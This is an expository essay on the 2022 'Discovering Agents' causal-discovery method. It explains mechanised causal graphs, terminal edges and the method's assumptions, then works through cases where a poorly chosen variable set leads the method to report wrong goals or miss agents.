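# Causal discovery of agents and its dependence on a chosen set of variables

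## How the 2022 method finds agents in a causal model

Causal discovery means working out, from data or experiments, which parts of a system influence which others. The result is usually a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. People mostly apply it to systems in which nobody is trying to achieve anything, such as the altitude and temperature of different places. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) applies causal discovery to agents. It describes experiments that would show which variables are decisions, which are the goals behind those decisions, and which decisions and goals belong to the same agent.

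A problem in AI safety motivated the method. Researchers in that field use causal influence diagrams to work out what a system would have an incentive to influence. These diagrams are graphs of a decision problem that mark what the system decides, what it knows at the time and what its reward depends on. Modellers had often drawn them without much justification. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a plain-language account for DeepMind, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked how anyone would know that a diagram accurately models a training setup. They answered that experiments can settle the question, provided that the modeller has first fixed a variable set, which is the list of variables to include.

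### Structural causal models and games

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, each with a random noise term and an equation that gives its value in terms of that noise and other variables. The causal graph has an arrow from W to V whenever V's equation depends on W. Such a model covers interventions as well as correlations. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause rain. The model represents both facts because setting V to some value replaces V's equation with that value and leaves every other equation unchanged. A soft intervention replaces V's equation with a different equation instead of a constant.

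A causal game adds agents to a causal model. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops the framework on which the 2022 method builds. Chance variables have equations as before. Utility variables are numbers whose sum an agent tries to maximize. A decision variable has no equation until an agent supplies a decision rule, which is a function from the information available at that decision to a choice, possibly a random one. An agent's policy consists of the rules for all its decisions. A game graph is a causal graph with each variable labelled as a decision, utility or chance variable, and with a colour for each agent.

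The timing of an intervention matters in a game, unlike in an ordinary causal model. If an experimenter changes the world before the agents have settled on their policies, and the agents know about the change, they can take it into account. If the change comes afterwards, they carry on with policies that may no longer make sense. The method depends on changes that agents can take into account.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

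Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. An agent does something because it expects a certain outcome and wants that outcome, so it would have acted differently had it known that the world worked differently. They therefore define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects on the world.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change the price if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is, in a sense, optimal for reducing the flow of water. But the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were widened, so it isn't an agent.

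The rock example distinguishes this definition from one that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018, on which a system is an agent if reference to an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that the 2018 definition depends only on what the system actually does, and the rock's behaviour perfectly fits the objective of blocking the pipe. They add that it fails in small problems, since a choice between left and right already has about as short a description as possible. Their own definition avoids both objections, but it concerns what a system would do under changed conditions, so applying it requires someone to change those conditions. They assume that the experimenter can, and leave discovery from observation alone to future work.

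### Mechanism variables

The paper's running example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and makes a choice, D, to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its new position, X, matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The variable U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is a chain, D → X → U.

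That chain doesn't show that D is a choice and U a goal, since a row of dominoes has the same graph. To express the difference, Kenton and colleagues pair each of the three ordinary variables, which they call object-level variables, with a mechanism variable that fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese distribution q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variable, and the arrows of interest run from one mechanism to another. In the mouse's case there should be an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D, because a mouse that learns of a change in the cheese distribution changes its rule.

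A mechanism intervention changes how a variable is determined and lets the agent learn about the change and adapt. For the mouse, the experimenter could move the cheese to the left in nine episodes out of ten, run many episodes, and observe the mouse's behaviour once it has stopped changing. (An exact measurement would take infinitely many episodes.) An object-level intervention happens in a single episode after the learning is over, so the mouse cannot prepare for it. For example, the experimenter could pick the mouse up and put it down in the left-hand square.

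An appendix to the paper starts with a model that has no arrow between the reward's mechanism (how rewards come about) and the policy, and derives one. The model describes a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly pulls one of several levers and collects a reward. Its policy in round two depends on which lever it pulled in round one and what reward it got, so the reward's mechanism influences the round-two policy through the round-one reward. Leaving the round-one lever and reward out of the graph turns this indirect influence into a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. The appendix then merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, so that intervening on one means setting it in both rounds and observing it means looking at round two. The result is the graph of an agent whose policy responds to how rewards come about. The arrow represents experience gathered in earlier rounds,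 so it doesn't imply that anything acts backward in time.

Most causal modelling rules out arrows from one mechanism to another. It assumes independent causal mechanisms, so changing how one variable comes about doesn't change how any other does. This assumption is reasonable for altitude and temperature. Kenton and colleagues have to drop it because their evidence of an agent is a mechanism that responds to another mechanism.

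### Algorithm 1: drawing the graph

Algorithm 1 takes the results of interventions on all the object-level and mechanism variables, and returns a mechanised causal graph with some arrows marked as terminal edges.

The method finds the arrows with a procedure called leave-one-out. To check whether W directly influences V, the experimenter holds every other variable at a fixed value, sets W first to one value and then to another, and compares the distribution of V in the two cases. If the distributions differ for at least one choice of the fixed values, an arrow goes from W to V. Because the other variables are fixed, W cannot influence V through them. The experimenter repeats this check for every ordered pair of variables. The procedure follows directly from the definition of a causal graph, so it works even when mechanisms influence each other in a circle, as the policies of two competing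 firms do.

The mouse problem has six variables, three object-level and three mechanism, and so thirty ordered pairs. Seven of these pairs have arrows. Changing D changes X, and changing X changes U, so there are arrows from D to X and from X to U. There is no arrow from D to U, because changing D with X held fixed does not change U. Each mechanism also has an arrow to its own object-level variable, which brings the total to five. The last two arrows run into the mouse's decision rule, and deriving them requires working out what the mouse should do.

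If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds in the remaining 30% of cases, so the mouse goes right. If q is changed to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left. Going right then succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%, so the mouse's rule changes to going left. This gives an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. If q is returned to 0.9 and p is set to 0.25, the ice usually sends the mouse to the side opposite the one it chose. Left is again the better choice, at 70%, which gives an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D.

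In general, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the rule flips when one of the two probabilities crosses one half and the other doesn't. An experimenter who only moved q from 0.9 to 0.6 would see the mouse go right both times and draw no arrow. The algorithm avoids this error because it tests all the available settings, but anyone who tests fewer could miss an arrow.

So far the slipperiness and the cheese distribution look alike, since the mouse's rule responds to both. Terminal edges separate them. The arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests:

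- The response of V's mechanism survives when the experimenter cuts W off from everything W affects. If so, the agent cares about W itself and not just about what W leads to.
- The response vanishes when the experimenter cuts V off from everything V affects. If so, V's mechanism was responding for the sake of something downstream.

Cutting a variable off means changing the mechanisms of its direct effects so that those effects no longer depend on their causes. The experimenter has to use mechanism interventions for this, because an agent that didn't know about the cut would behave as before.

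The arrow from the cheese distribution to the mouse's rule is terminal because it passes both tests. In the first, U affects nothing, so there is nothing to cut and the rule still responds to q. In the second, the mouse lands in the right-hand square whatever it chooses. It then gets the cheese with probability q either way, so it has no reason to prefer one choice and its rule stops responding to q. The arrow from the slipperiness to the rule isn't terminal because it fails the first test. If the cheese arrives half the time regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, so changes in p don't change its rule.

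| Setting | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| Position ignores choice (always right-hand square), q = 0.9 | 90% | 90% | tie |
| Position ignores choice (always right-hand square), q = 0.1 | 10% | 10% | tie |
| Cheese ignores position (half the time), p = 0.75 | 50% | 50% | tie |
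| Cheese ignores position (half the time), p = 0.25 | 50% | 50% | tie |

The mouse example doesn't need the second test to rule anything out, but a content recommender that Kenton and colleagues analyse does. The recommender's goal is the number of clicks predicted by a user model that the developers fitted to past clicks. If people start to react differently to what the system shows them, the fitted model changes too, so the mechanism of the predicted clicks responds to the mechanism of the users' opinions. Predicted clicks affect nothing further in the graph, so the second test has nothing to cut and the response persists. The edge is therefore not terminal, which is the right answer because predicted clicks are not a decision. The edge is still informative because it is the first step of a path from the users' reactions to the recommender's policy. Earlier work had judged this design safe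 on the grounds that the system had no incentive to steer its users' opinions.

When a reader of his forum post on the paper asked how much computation the method needs, Zachary Kenton (zac_kenton, 2022, *Discovering Agents*) guessed, without having considered it in great detail, that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but for each pair the algorithm as written also runs through every combination of values of all the other variables, and with n two-valued variables there are 2^(n − 2) combinations. The paper mentions faster procedures, which usually need stronger assumptions. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied in the same thread that he saw the value of the work in clarifying concepts and that the existence of practical algorithms was "almost irrelevant" to it.

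### Algorithm 2: labelling decisions, goals and agents

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to label the variables and needs no further experiments. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, a utility if one leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. The mouse problem has a single terminal edge, from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. So D is a decision, U is a utility, and X, where the mouse ends up, is a chance variable that the mouse values only as a way to the cheese. The algorithm then drops the mechanisms and returns the labelled chain D → X → U. If the mechanisms in a three-variable chain don't respond to each other, as with the dominoes, there are no terminal edges and the output is an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

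The algorithm sorts decisions and utilities into agents by ignoring the direction of the terminal edges and giving each connected group its own colour. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning (the training of a system by reward). The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The actor's goal is a high rating for its action, and the critic's goal is a small gap between that rating and the reward that follows. A terminal edge runs from each component's goal to its decision, but none connects the actor's pair to the critic's, so the algorithm reports two agents.

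Counting the agents correctly matters for safety analysis. Paul Christiano pointed out to the researchers in 2019 that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as its only agent. The standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world or its reward, which is plainly wrong. The algorithms would have shown that the diagram was missing an agent.

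The 2022 method gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether a variable is a decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, mentions this as a shortcoming, along with the need for someone to sort the variables into object-level and mechanism variables by hand. It instead proposes a numerical measure of how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it acts at random. In the paper's version of the mouse problem, the mouse can tell where the cheese is. The mouse scores 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese and 0.19 if it does so four times in five.

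### Why a frozen policy does not count

Some systems adapt only when considered together with the process that made them. Kenton and colleagues' first example is a thermostat. If the heater is rewired so that it cools the room, a thermostat already on the wall will still turn it on when the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change to the heater, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its design process does adapt, so that larger system is an agent.

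The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is usually frozen after training. If the effects of its actions then change, it keeps doing what it did before, so the experiments of Algorithm 1 find no arrow into its mechanism. But retraining from scratch in the changed environment produces a different policy. On this account, the agent is the training process, with the policy as its product. Applying Algorithm 1 to such a system would therefore require a new training run for every setting of the mechanisms. This explains why the paper says automatic discovery should work best where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations.

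Kenton and colleagues admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. In the forum thread, Everitt extended the point to biology, arguing that a spinal reflex reflects a decision by evolution because it would be different had humans evolved in a different world. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves, as humans do without evolving again. In a later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggested separating these cases by the timescale on which a system adapts. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species grows thicker fur over many generations.

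The distinction between agents and non-agents isn't always sharp. The rock in the pipe was not an agent because it would have been the same if the pipe were different. But if a plumber had chosen the rock to fit, rock and plumber together would pass the test, so the verdict can depend on a history that isn't visible in the object. Large language models are another unclear case. Their weights are frozen after training, but as MacDermott and colleagues observe, they can be taught some things in the prompt. A model that reads that the cheese has moved and changes its plan has adapted without retraining, at least if we treat the message as information about how the world works rather than as another input to a fixed rule. The 2022 paper allows for such cases, since its claim is only that a trained policy "in general" won't be an agent.

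### The five assumptions and Theorem 1

The authors prove that the two algorithms together give the right answer under five assumptions. In plain words:

1. Each agent forms a cluster of its own. Draw only the decisions and utilities, and connect a decision to a utility of the same agent if it affects that utility by a route that doesn't pass through another of the agent's utilities. Every connected cluster must then be exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
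2. Agents play optimally in every situation that could arise, given what the other agents do, and they go on doing so whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes. This includes their finding out about the interventions.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed way, so that they never switch between two equally good rules for no reason.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges coming into their mechanisms. Nothing in nature responds to other mechanisms in the way that an agent would.
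5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way whatever.

If a causal game satisfies all five conditions, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns the true game graph, with the correct arrows, labels and grouping into agents (Theorem 1).

The proof starts with a real decision D and a real utility U somewhere downstream of it. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can turn the route between them into a chain of copies, so that U is 1 exactly when D is 1. An optimal agent then chooses 1. If the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent chooses 0, so its rule has responded to U's mechanism. If the experimenter instead cuts D off from its effects, all rules become equally good, and by the third assumption the agent doesn't switch. The edge from U's mechanism to D's is therefore terminal, as it should be. The other direction of the proof starts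 with a variable W that is not a utility. Once the experimenter cuts W off from its effects, its mechanism can't affect any agent's expected utility, so no optimal agent responds to it and W gets no utility label.

These conditions are demanding, since no animal or trained network plays optimally in every situation, and few experimenters can rebuild a system's workings at will. The appendix also assumes that the model's equations have exactly one solution under every intervention, although games often have several equilibria. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which Algorithm 2 will still find a given decision: the variable set must contain the utility or a variable on a causal path to it, that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and there must be interventions that change the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions,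 the algorithm may also report decisions that aren't there.

*Discovering Agents* describes the first assumption as the most troublesome and gives two cases in which it fails. In the first, an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without observing them directly, so the two share one utility variable. Terminal edges then connect all their decisions, and the algorithm reports a single agent. In the second, a red agent's choice affects a blue agent's utility but not its own. The red agent's policy can still affect its own utility, because the blue agent adapts to that policy and the blue agent's choice affects the red agent's utility. The algorithm misses the red agent and labels its decision and utility as chance variables.

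The theorem also assumes that the model has the same variables as the real game. This condition is not on the list because it is already part of the theorem's wording. The theorem starts with a real game, applies the algorithms to interventions on that game's variables, and concludes that the model's graph equals the real one. Two graphs can be equal only if they have the same nodes, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that leaves a variable out. *Discovering Agents* says in its discussion that the labels depend on which variables are in the model, but the abstract of the 2022 version doesn't mention this. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The proof relies on the same condition when it cuts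 W off from its effects and infers that nobody can have a reason to respond to W any more, because the experimenter can only cut W off from effects that are in the graph.

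## What the method reports when the real target is not among its variables

Kenton and colleagues briefly discuss a missing target, a case their theorem does not cover. They say that if an agent's utility variable is left out of the variable set but some of the variables directly affecting it are included, the algorithms will label those variables as utilities. Similarly, their weaker conditions for finding a decision accept a mediator, meaning a variable on the causal path to the utility, in place of the utility itself.

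The first of the four cases below turns out roughly as these two remarks suggest. The method still finds the agent, and the goal it reports is one step short of the real one, so omitting the target is fairly harmless. The other three cases turn out differently. All four are new calculations with the paper's algorithms and do not appear in *Discovering Agents*.

Each case uses leave-one-out to find the arrows and then applies the two cutting tests for a terminal edge, which make up Definition 3 in the paper. Most of the problems arise because an experimenter can only cut effects that are in the variable set. The agents play optimally and break ties in a fixed way, so none of the errors comes from poor or inconsistent play.

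### The mouse without the cheese

Suppose the experimenter records the mouse's choice D and its position X, but not whether the mouse gets the cheese. The cheese is still in the right-hand square 90% of the time, and the experimenter doesn't vary this because it isn't among the chosen variables.

The only mechanisms left are the mouse's decision rule and the slipperiness p. The mouse goes right at p = 0.75 and left at p = 0.25, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of D. This arrow failed the first test when the cheese was among the variables. Now X has no effects among the variables, so there are none to cut, and the mouse's decision rule still responds to p.

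The other half of the definition requires cutting D off from X. Here the experimenter cuts and varies the same mechanism, so they can compare only settings in which the position ignores the choice, such as "always left" and "always right". The mouse can't affect anything under either setting and keeps the same rule. The arrow is therefore terminal, and the algorithms label D a decision and X a utility.

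We can infer which square the mouse prefers from its choices, though not from these labels. At both settings of p, the mouse picks the direction that gives it a 75% chance of landing in the right-hand square, so the natural reading is that it wants to be there. This models the mouse perfectly as long as the cheese distribution stays the same. The mouse has a 90% chance of getting cheese on the right and a 10% chance on the left, so a mouse that valued the squares themselves at 0.9 and 0.1 would make the same choice at every value of p.

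Then someone changes how the cheese is placed, so that it is on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse learns of the change. With p back at 0.75, the model predicts that the mouse will keep heading right, which would get it the cheese 30% of the time, but the real mouse heads left and gets it 70% of the time.

The reported goal also depends on where the cheese was during the experiments. If it had mostly been on the left, the method would have reported that the same mouse wanted the left-hand square. If it had been on each side half the time, the mouse would have had no reason to prefer either square and would have ignored the slipperiness. The algorithms would then have found no agent, even though the variables included a mediator. This is consistent with the paper's conditions, which also require some available intervention to change the best policy. But an experimenter who doesn't know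 about the cheese can't tell whether that condition holds.

If the position is left out instead of the cheese, the algorithms still correctly report a mouse that wants cheese. With only D and U recorded, the mechanism of U combines the slipperiness with the cheese distribution, the mouse responds to that mechanism, and the arrow satisfies both parts of the definition.

### The umbrella carrier with the rain recorded

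In the second case, a person decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. The variables are D, the choice to carry it, X, whether the person is covered, and S, whether it rains. The person wants to be covered exactly when it rains, but this target is not one of the variables.

If carrying the umbrella means being covered, carrying it succeeds whenever it rains and leaving it at home succeeds whenever it doesn't. At an 80% chance of rain, carrying it succeeds 80% of the time and leaving it 20%, so the person carries it. At a 30% chance, carrying it succeeds 30% of the time and leaving it 70%, so the person leaves it at home. The rule responds to the mechanism of S.

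That arrow is terminal. The only thing S affects in this story is the omitted target, so S has no recorded effects to cut and the response remains. The experimenter could cut D off from its effects by putting a roof over the whole route. The umbrella would then make no difference, and the person would do the same thing at 80% as at 30%.

The arrow from the mechanism of X is also terminal. The experimenter could break the person's umbrella and have a friend meet them with a working one only if they leave their own at home. The person now gets wet if they carry their umbrella, so at an 80% chance of rain they switch to leaving it at home. X has no recorded effects either, and the response disappears under the roof, as before. The algorithms therefore label both X and S as utilities, as the paper's rule about missing targets implies.

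One problem with this result is that the person can't affect the rain. Kenton and colleagues say that terminal edges mark what an agent cares about for its own sake, so their graph would describe the person as caring about the weather in itself. The person's choices give no evidence of that, because someone who loved rain and someone who hated it would carry the umbrella on the same days, as long as both wanted to be covered exactly when it rained.

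The other problem is arithmetical. In the paper's framework, an agent's utility is the sum of its utility variables. Let f be the value that the person puts on being covered or uncovered, and g the value of rain or no rain. With the umbrella working normally, the expected advantage of carrying it is

[f(covered) + average of g] − [f(uncovered) + average of g] = f(covered) − f(uncovered)

The chance of rain has dropped out. If the difference is positive, the person should carry the umbrella at both an 80% and a 30% chance of rain, and if it is negative, at neither. If it is zero, the choices tie and the person breaks the tie the same way both times. So no choice of f and g reproduces the person's behavior. The mouse model fitted every experiment used to build it and failed later, but this model does not fit even its original experiments, which might at least alert someone to the omission.

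A different definition of utility would remove the arithmetical problem. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a utility as a function of the variables in the graph rather than as another variable. Their reason is that if one agent wanted more bicycles in the world and another wanted fewer, separate utility variables for the two would be linked by logic, not by cause and effect. Their function may depend on several variables, although they mostly consider functions of one. A function that equals 1 when X and S match and 0 otherwise fits all of the umbrella carrier's choices.

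On this definition, the labels on X and S are arguably correct, since both variables enter the function. But the labels alone don't determine the function, so somebody still has to find it. Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that every variable counts as an agent under this definition if its utility function can be constant, so they separately define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour changes in some circumstances.

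The result changes again if the person looks out of the window before deciding. The best policy is then to carry the umbrella if it is raining and leave it otherwise, whatever the chance of rain. This policy no longer responds to the mechanism of S, so the algorithms label S as a chance variable and X as the only utility. That removes the odd label on S, but the model is still wrong, since a person who valued only being covered would have no reason to look at the weather. The case is also an exception to the paper's rule, because S directly affects the omitted target but gets no utility label.

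### The umbrella carrier with only the choice and the rain

Now suppose the experimenter forgets to record whether the person is covered, so the variable set contains only D and S. The person still carries the umbrella at an 80% chance of rain and leaves it behind at 30%, so an arrow still runs from the mechanism of S to the mechanism of D. Cutting S off from its effects still changes nothing.

But D now has no recorded effects for the experimenter to cut off, so the person's rule keeps responding to the chance of rain when it was supposed to stop. This means the arrow isn't terminal. There are no other arrows between mechanisms, so the algorithms label both variables as chance variables and report no agent.

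The same part of the definition correctly kept the content recommender's predicted clicks from counting as a decision. That case and the umbrella carrier's look the same within the variable set, because in both, one mechanism responds to another and no recorded downstream effect explains the response. The umbrella carrier is responding because of a downstream effect that isn't among the variables, while no downstream effect, recorded or not, explains the predicted clicks' response.

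This failure fits the paper's requirement that the list of variables include the target or a mediator. Adding other effects of the decision wouldn't help. For example, if the experimenter recorded the weight of the person's bag, they could stop the choice from affecting it, but the person would still want the umbrella when rain was likely.

Even a recorded mediator isn't always enough. For example, an agent might press one of two buttons, 0 or 1, each of which sets two dials to its number. The agent wants the dials to agree, but the variable set contains the button and the first dial, not the second dial or whether the dials agree.

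When the experimenter fixes the first dial at 0 or 1, the agent presses the same number so that the second dial will match the first. There is therefore an arrow from the first dial's mechanism to the agent's rule. But fixing the first dial also cuts the button off from its only recorded effect, and the agent still responds, so the arrow isn't terminal and the algorithms miss the agent.

The first dial is a mediator here, its mechanism shapes the agent's behaviour, and the interventions change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to. All of the paper's listed conditions hold, but they don't quite guarantee that the algorithms will find the decision. The cut works only if every causal path from the decision to the target passes through a recorded variable.

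### A number recorded too coarsely

In the last case, the variable is on the list but lacks the detail the agent cares about. An agent presses one of four keys, numbered 0 to 3, and the key's number appears on a screen. The agent wants the number to be odd. The experimenter records only D, the key pressed, and C, whether the number on the screen is at least 2.

To run the algorithms, the experimenter has to change how C depends on the key. Each of the four keys can give a high or a low number, so there are 16 possible settings. The experimenter can't set C directly and has to put a number on the screen instead. Two numbers would produce each value of C. The table shows three rules for choosing between them, each of which can produce all 16 settings.

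| Rule for choosing the number | Keys that the agent prefers | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Odd keys show odd numbers and even keys show even numbers | Odd keys, at every setting of C | No agent |
| High is always 3 and low is always 0 | Keys that give a high number | Agent that wants high numbers |
| High is always 2 and low is always 1 | Keys that give a low number | Agent that wants low numbers |

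Under the rule that matches odd with odd, the agent can always get an odd number by pressing an odd key, so its behaviour never depends on C's mechanism and there is no arrow. Under the other two rules, whether the number is odd depends entirely on whether it is high, and the agent responds to every relevant change. C has no recorded effects, and once C no longer depends on the key, the screen shows the same number whatever the agent presses. The arrow is therefore terminal, and the method identifies C as the utility.

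Suppose the rule is inconsistent, so that odd keys give odd numbers when C is fixed at high, but even keys give odd numbers when C is fixed at low. The agent then changes keys between the two settings even though its choice no longer affects C. This response disqualifies the arrow, and the agent disappears from the final graph.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004) describe the general problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They call a manipulation ambiguous when specifying a variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL. In their hypothetical figures, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. A "medium" total can mean high HDL with low LDL, which gives a 10% risk, or low HDL with high LDL, which gives an 80% risk. The figures imply a risk of about 48%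 across the whole population, so bringing someone to medium total cholesterol might help them a great deal or do serious harm.

Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer what setting total cholesterol to medium would do. One could give the whole range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying variables, or say "can't tell". The misleading answer is to give one possible effect as if it were the only one. They point out that a randomised trial would give this kind of answer, and that nothing in the trial would indicate that the result depended on how the doctors had changed the cholesterol. Likewise, under each rule in the table, the agent algorithms return one definite graph with no indication that another rule would have given a different one.

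The ambiguity doesn't always matter. In a second version of the cholesterol example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate, and note that a manipulation can have a determinate effect on one variable and not on another. Similarly, if the agent with the keys had wanted a number of at least 2, all the rules in the table would have given the correct report. So whether C is detailed enough depends on what the agent wants, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out.

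Coarse variables can even leave the direction of causation unclear. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with two averages, one of X₁ and X₂ and the other of Y₁ and Y₂. X₁ affects Y₁, but Y₂ affects X₂. Changing the first average through X₁ therefore changes the second, but changing it through X₂ doesn't. The paper argues that everyday causal talk is often about variables like these. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, add that ill-defined variables can lead standard causal discovery methods to mistaken conclusions, so the problem isn't limited to agents.

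One response is to treat a coarse setting as a probability distribution over the detailed settings it covers, as Xia and Bareinboim (2025) propose in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. In their example, one cheap insurance plan gets claims approved 90% of the time and another 10%. "Buying a cheap plan" then means buying one or the other with given probabilities.

This makes the intervention on C well defined, but the reported goal now depends on the probabilities. Suppose a high number is odd with probability a and a low number is odd with probability b. The agent prefers high numbers if a is larger than b and low numbers if b is larger. If the experimenter picks between 2 and 3, and between 0 and 1, with equal probability within each pair, then a and b are both one half, so the agent is indifferent and the algorithms report no agent.

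Kenton and colleagues partly anticipated the difficulty. They advise modellers to make it fully clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism, and they say that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms discover agents. But clarity isn't enough here, since an experimenter could write down any rule in the table and follow it exactly.

The rule matching odd with odd misses the agent, although it interferes least and so may seem the proper one. It is the only rule that leaves the screen unchanged when the experimenter asks for C to depend on the keys as it already does. The "3 or 0" rule would change what two of the four keys display.

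Judging the rule by its results can make a model impossible to refute. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, describe a researcher who accepts something as a genuine intervention only if the outcome matches her model. They prove that, on a formal version of this standard, no experiment could refute any model that fits the data from the undisturbed system. Somebody convinced that the agent wants high numbers could likewise dismiss the other rules as failed attempts to set C. The 2026 framework of Jørgensen and colleagues instead requires an explicit mapping from detailed changes to coarse ones. It places few restrictions on the mapping, and they think any further ones must come from the particular context.

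When discussing how to make the algorithms more efficient, Kenton suggested merging variables into coarser ones. He expected that this could change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether there was an agent at all, though he said he had no results on the question. The agent with the keys is a counterexample to this guess under the rule that matches odd with odd. The umbrella carrier is another, if dropping a variable counts as coarsening the model.

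### Side effects and consequences of the target

Even when the target is missing, the method labels only some of the variables that a decision affects as utilities. Suppose we add a bell to the mouse example without the cheese, and the bell rings when the mouse is in the right-hand square. The mouse's choice affects the bell, but moving the bell to the left-hand square doesn't change the choice, so there is no arrow from the bell's mechanism to the mouse's rule. The algorithms correctly leave the bell unlabelled. They still label the mouse's position as a utility, because the mouse cares just as much about where it ends up when the bell is disconnected.

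Kenton and colleagues present this as an advantage of their definition, which distinguishes an incidental influence from one that the system would adjust its behaviour to maintain. The bell, for example, rings most often when the mouse gets the cheese, so anyone relying on correlations might easily mistake it for the goal.

A consequence of the target is harder to deal with than a side effect of the decision. Suppose the mouse squeaks when it eats the cheese, and the experimenter records the choice, the position and whether a microphone picks up a squeak, but not the cheese. To make squeaks come from the left-hand square, the experimenter could move the cheese there or tamper with the microphone's signal. The mouse responds only if the cheese is moved.

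If the experimenter always moves the cheese, the squeak takes the place of the cheese in the graph, and the algorithms report that the mouse wants to squeak. If the experimenter tampers with the signal every time instead, the squeak gets no label and the position is the utility again. This ambiguity arises because the squeak's mechanism now combines two links, from position to cheese and from cheese to squeak, and the mouse cares about only one of them. It doesn't arise from coarseness, since the squeak isn't a coarse variable.

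### Four kinds of error

The errors in these cases fall into four kinds, and they matter for different reasons.

The first is a substituted target, where the algorithms find the agent but give it a goal that only correlates with the real one. Examples are the mouse that supposedly wants the right-hand square and the agent that supposedly wants high numbers. Such a model can be accurate as long as the correlation stays the same, but it fails when the correlation changes. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know what a system would do in unfamiliar conditions.

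A spurious target is a utility label on something that the agent doesn't value for its own sake and can't influence, like the rain. The label has some basis, because the umbrella carrier would have a use for a machine that controlled the weather. But they would use it to make the weather match whether they had the umbrella, whereas the label suggests that they would want more rain or less of it.

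Using the wrong form of utility is a separate mistake, although the umbrella carrier's model contains both mistakes. With this one, the labelled variables may all be relevant, but adding up their values can't express how they matter together. Removing the label from the rain wouldn't help, because the value of being covered to this person depends on whether it's raining. The model needs either a utility that depends on both variables jointly or the omitted target as a variable.

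The last of the four outcomes, a missed agent, is probably the worst for safety analysis, since a graph with no decisions gives an analyst no incentives to examine. The umbrella carrier at least produces a non-terminal arrow between mechanisms in the mechanised causal graph, though Algorithm 2 then discards it. The agent with the four keys produces no such arrow when odd keys always show odd numbers.

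## The view that agents and goals exist only relative to chosen variables

On one view, something is a decision or a goal only relative to a choice of variables. On this view, the modeller who left out the cheese and found that the mouse wants the right-hand square described the mouse correctly, given the variables chosen. Calling these results errors assumes that the mouse wants cheese whether or not the model includes a variable for it.

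Kenton and colleagues lean toward this view in their discussion. They say the labels have meaning only relative to the variables in the model, and they call a choice of variables a frame. As with their rule about missing utilities, if the model omits the real decision but includes some of the variables it directly affects, the algorithms will label those variables as decisions instead.

### One thermometer, three models

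An appendix to *Discovering Agents* illustrates the point with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds a thermometer (T) from it, and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not (C), giving the causal chain B → T → C.

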